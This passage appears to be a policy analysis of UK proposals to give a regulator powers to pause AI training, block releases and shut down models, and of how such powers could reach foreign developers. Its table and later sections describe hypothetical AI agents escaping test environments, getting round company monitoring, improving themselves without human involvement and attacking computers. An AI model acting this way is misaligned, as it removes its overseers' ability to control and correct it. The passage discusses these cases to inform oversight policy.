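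Under the two British proposals, an evaluator or the regulator should notice missing evidence before a model is released, so users would not spend three weeks with a model whose risks nobody outside the company had examined. Much would depend on which models were designated. A general chatbot might not look like a high risk to human rights until somebody used it to screen job applicants, so the JCHR's approval scheme could miss a model that the BIST Committee's bill was designed to catch.

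MPs could pass a more modest law that copies California's duty to publish on the day of release and adds a fine based on turnover, as in the Online Safety Act. The law would not improve a poor assessment, but it would have reduced the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro to whether a document was on Google's website on 25 March 2025.

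## Proposals for a power to stop a model, and companies based abroad

A fine for a late safety report comes after people have started using the model. The BIST Committee also wants a regulator that can stop a developer before it releases a model, or while the model is still in training. No British body can do that now, and most of the companies a regulator might want to stop train their models in the United States or China.

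### What a regulator could stop

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The committee's list of ten gaps also includes weak controls on models that companies use internally before release, and on releases that nobody can reverse.

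A power limited to banning releases would not have covered the incidents of summer 2026, because the companies were still testing or developing the models involved. The committee's general test is whether the risks can be adequately controlled, and it is fairly easy to guess what might fail that test at each stage.

| Stage | What the regulator could do | Evidence that might justify it | Main difficulty |
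|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause it | Early tests show a dangerous ability for which the developer has no safeguards | Only the developer sees a half-trained model |
| Testing | Pause it | An agent escapes from its test environment | Stopping the tests also delays finding out what went wrong |
| Use inside the company | Enforce containment | A model gets round the company's monitoring | There are no customers to notice |
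| Release | Delay or prohibit it | An independent assessment is missing or finds serious faults | A rival may release something similar |
| A service already on sale | Suspend it | A serious incident, or a dangerous ability found late | Hospitals and businesses may rely on the service |
| Published weights | Act before publication only | Tests with the safeguards removed | Nobody can recall the copies |

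AI models are hardest to police when their developers use them internally. In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published expert recommendations that would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and let the state limit the use of AI to design AI (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026)). A British regulator would need similar figures to know which companies to examine.

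### Who would decide, and how a company could appeal

Ministers would set the limits and AISI would supply technical evidence, but the regulator would issue the order. This would make it harder for a company or the White House to get an order dropped by putting pressure on a minister. Alex Sobel's draft bill on superintelligence would instead give ministers the power to stop an activity. This also has an advantage, because switching off a service that hospitals use is partly a political decision, and MPs can question a minister about it.

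California's experts propose a stricter test for stopping a model than the BIST Committee's. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate. The proposal would apply only if California's legislature passed it.

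A regulator that waited until a catastrophe was imminent could act too late. AISI warned Andy Burnham that signs of AI improving itself without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. A regulator could meet the BIST Committee's test earlier, but a company could reasonably complain that it did not know what "adequately" meant. Ministers could largely answer that complaint by publishing their limits in advance, for example by naming the abilities a model must not have without particular safeguards.

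The committee refers to a "right of challenge", but the Society for Computers & Law's account names no court or tribunal to hear a challenge. California's plan is clearer, because an order would take effect at once and the developer could ask a judge to suspend it.

Britain has used much the same arrangement in workplaces for half a century. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can prohibit it immediately. The employer has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, and the ban stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal lifts it. Keeping the ban in force seems the right default for a dangerous model too. If the order were suspended, the developer could publish the model's weights before the hearing. If it stays in force and the developer wins, the developer has lost some weeks.

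The JCHR also wants a regulator that could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones after they go on sale, as Ludlam and colleagues explain. Withdrawal works well for recruitment software that rejects too many women, because the harm stops when employers stop using it, but much less well for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Copies that the developer does not control

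In October, OpenAI and Anthropic promised MPs that they would act if British agencies showed them that a model was dangerous, but this promise covers only models they control. TVN24 concluded that a developer therefore cannot use a "kill switch" in every situation.

Whether a developer can switch off a model depends on where the model is running. If customers reach it through the developer's own website or app, the developer can close the service. If a cloud company hosts it, the developer has to rely on its contract with the host, and the resulting delay could matter in an emergency. A British regulator would probably need to send its order to both the developer and the host. Developers could also promise MPs that every hosting contract will require the host to shut down a model on request, which would be more useful than the commitment they gave in October.

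The shutdown switch also has to work, and an automated one failed on 20 September. California's experts want large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and a British bill could require a yearly shutdown drill.

Neither company can control weights it has already published, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers and change it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Safeguards trained into a model also offer little protection. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

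The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a regulator can stop an open-weight model. An assessment then should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. A cautious regulator might also require the developer to offer the model as an ordinary online service for a few months first, since it often becomes clear what a model can do only after many people have used it.

There are good reasons not to go further. Researchers can examine an open-weight model, and a small business can run one without sending its data abroad. Open-weight models also give Britain some security, because no foreign government can cut off a model that is already on British computers. The BIST Committee is more worried about the spread of foreign models, noting that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models, that these are cheap and easy to adopt, and that AI systems from abroad could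 become widely embedded in the economy. A British publication rule would bind Google DeepMind, and perhaps Meta, but Alibaba could ignore it.

### Why the government rejected a "kill switch"

The government rejected the peers' proposal for emergency powers over data centres and AI systems, arguing that Britain could not simply turn AI off or stop people misusing it abroad. That is a weak objection to a power to shut down one dangerous system in a British data centre. A stronger objection is that the same computers may be running services for a bank or a hospital, so the regulator would need to know in advance which other services a shutdown would stop.

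Ministers could also argue that they already have emergency powers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations, which can prohibit particular activities, when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. No government has used this power, even during the Covid pandemic, and it is available only when an emergency has happened or is about to happen. Ministers might be able to use it against an AI agent attacking the electricity grid, but not against a training run that looks likely to produce such an agent.

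Downing Street said in September that it was studying specific interventions on national security risks, according to Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología* ("OpenAI urges British lawmakers to control the technology"). A power to stop one named system would fit that description, so it might have a better chance.

### What Britain can use against a foreign developer

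#### Staff and offices

Google DeepMind is the easiest developer for the UK to act against. Its headquarters, many of its researchers and its chair, Demis Hassabis, are in London, so a British court could order named people to stop a training run even if the computers were abroad. OpenAI said in February 2026 that London would become its largest research base outside the United States, which gives Britain a little more influence over that company.

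However, an order to staff in London would not stop a team in San Francisco. A company that expected such orders could also move its most sensitive work, so the power would fall hardest on the developer that has invested most in Britain.

#### Customers

A regulator could ban a company from selling a model in Britain and ask a court to make internet providers and app stores block it. This would protect people from a chatbot that gives usable instructions for a weapon, unless they disguised their location. It would not stop an agent that escapes from an American laboratory from attacking a British computer, because the agent could do that even if the model were not on sale in Britain.

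#### Data centres

The operator of a British data centre has to obey British law, whoever owns the model. But a developer whose model was shut down in a British data centre could usually serve the same customers from another country. The power to stop a model would be more useful to a regulator if companies did their largest training runs in Britain.

Australia's parliamentary inquiry into AI recommends licences for facilities such as large data centres, with standards on power, water and location, according to Piper Alderman. Britain could adopt similar licences and add a safety condition requiring operators to know which large models they are running and to be able to isolate any one of them on a regulator's order.

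#### Fines

Several Acts already let British regulators calculate fines from a company's worldwide turnover, so a maximum fine could exceed everything a developer earns in Britain. Such a fine could be hard to collect from an American developer, because American courts generally refuse to enforce another government's fines. Regulators would then have to rely on the company's British subsidiary, its property in Britain and the money its British customers pay.

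All of these levers depend on the company wanting to keep its British business. They are strongest over sales to people in Britain and weakest over training abroad, and training is the stage where the BIST Committee most wants a new power.

### How the Online Safety Act has worked abroad

The Online Safety Act is the best British test of these measures because it applies to foreign services that have many UK users or target people in the UK. So far, the results have varied mainly with how much each service has to lose.

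| Service | What Ofcom did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| X | Opened an investigation in January 2026 into images made with Grok | Grok's owner restricted the tool. Ofcom had reached no decision by mid-October |
| Pornhub | Required age checks from July 2025 | The site introduced them, then in February 2026 shut out UK visitors who had not already proved their age |
| AVS Group, a company in Belize that runs 18 pornographic websites | Fined it £1 million in December 2025 | Ofcom still did not consider its age checks effective when it imposed the fine |
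| An online suicide forum | Opened an investigation in April 2025 | The forum blocked UK visitors in July, but Ofcom later found signs that people in Britain could still reach it |
| 4chan, an American message board | Fined it £20,000 in October 2025 and £520,000 in March 2026 | It refused to pay, and sued Ofcom in a court in Washington |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta resemble X much more than 4chan. They have offices, customers and reputations in Britain, and want to sell to its government. Meta, X and TikTok fought Ofcom's information demands in the High Court and lost, but they did argue their case there, which 4chan has not done. An open-weight developer in China with no British office would be closer to 4chan, and its model could stay available without the developer's own website because other people could share copies.

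The comparison is imperfect because Ofcom is asking companies to change what people in Britain see, which they can do without changing their service elsewhere. A pause in training would affect every customer worldwide, so a developer would resist it much harder, and the threat of losing the British market might not be enough to make it comply.

Italy has already used something close to a stop order against AI companies. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users, then reopened it four weeks later after adding privacy information and an age question. The authority issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, after DeepSeek had said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores,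 but the company had published the weights of its main model ten days earlier, so anybody in Italy could still download them.

### Pressure from Washington

The American government, as well as the company, might respond to a British order against an American developer. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs, and limits on exports of advanced chips, against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. The same month, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission warned large American companies that they might break US law if they weakened their American users' privacy to comply with foreign laws, including the Online Safety Act. In December the United States suspended a technology agreement it had signed with Britain three months earlier.

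Avoiding regulation has not protected Britain from American tariffs either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* records that the Trump administration justified new tariffs partly by citing Britain's lack of safeguards against goods made with forced labour. Ministers have since indicated they will legislate. The committee had concluded in July 2026 that negotiations with Washington had produced neither a new economic relationship nor certainty about trade. If the government expects tariffs whatever it does, it has less reason to give up an AI law to prevent them.

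Losing access to the models is a more serious worry. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI, which shows that the American government can interrupt Britain's access when it wants to. The episode does not show that regulation causes such restrictions, because Britain had no AI safety law for the White House to object to. But ministers will reasonably ask whether a stop order would give the American government another excuse to restrict access.

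A company could also choose to withhold a product. Jonathan Reynolds thinks compulsory tests might lead to that, and Pornhub's partial withdrawal suggests the risk is real. But frontier developers have shown little sign of wanting to leave. According to Vanguardia, OpenAI told the government in September that it supported stricter British rules for the few companies with the most powerful systems, as long as start-ups were exempt. Obeying an order to stop a model would be harder than supporting rules in general.

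The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the US government to have the authority to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also asked Congress to stop developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train later ones, and said Anthropic would delay the main stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

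If Congress agreed, Britain would be a good deal safer without passing a law of its own, because an American order would apply where most leading models are trained. But American officials would decide what was dangerous, and they might not act first on a model that threatened Britain's payments system. British ministers would at least want a right to send evidence and get a quick answer, which an international agreement could provide.

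### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Of the four guardrails he listed for MPs (human control, openness from developers, independent checks and AI for the public good), human control is the closest to a power to stop a model. But the wording published by 10 Downing Street leaves open who would stop a model if its developer will not, and whether one country can ask another to do it. These are the points that matter most to a country that gets most of its AI from abroad. AISI's draft technical standards, due before the next G20 meeting in Miami, could start by describing what a reliable shutdown looks like. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other governments.

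Burnham told MPs that waiting until the summit to respond would be too late, UA.News reported. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete doubles every five months. At that rate, it would double twice more before the leaders met.

The BIST Committee wants something firmer than a summit declaration, which would not be legally binding. It has asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. It also wants the government to assess the options for a treaty and to name negotiating priorities, responsible ministers and milestones by mid-February. The priorities should include co-operation on model access, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

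Britain, the United States and the EU signed a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country can choose how to apply it to private companies, and none has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. A treaty on stopping dangerous models would need much more specific rules on both points.

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can block an agreement. In September Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said that some joint guardrails were necessary but gave no details. Britain's record is also mixed. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing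 to sign the final declaration.

If the US government did not take part, Britain could still act with other countries that buy American AI. Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft, and Britain and much of Europe closed their airspace to it while the American regulator still considered it safe. The United States then grounded it on 13 March, three days after the crash. Boeing could not sell many aircraft that most of the world had banned. A similar group of countries could make it very expensive to release a model they considered dangerous, though not to train one and use it privately in California.
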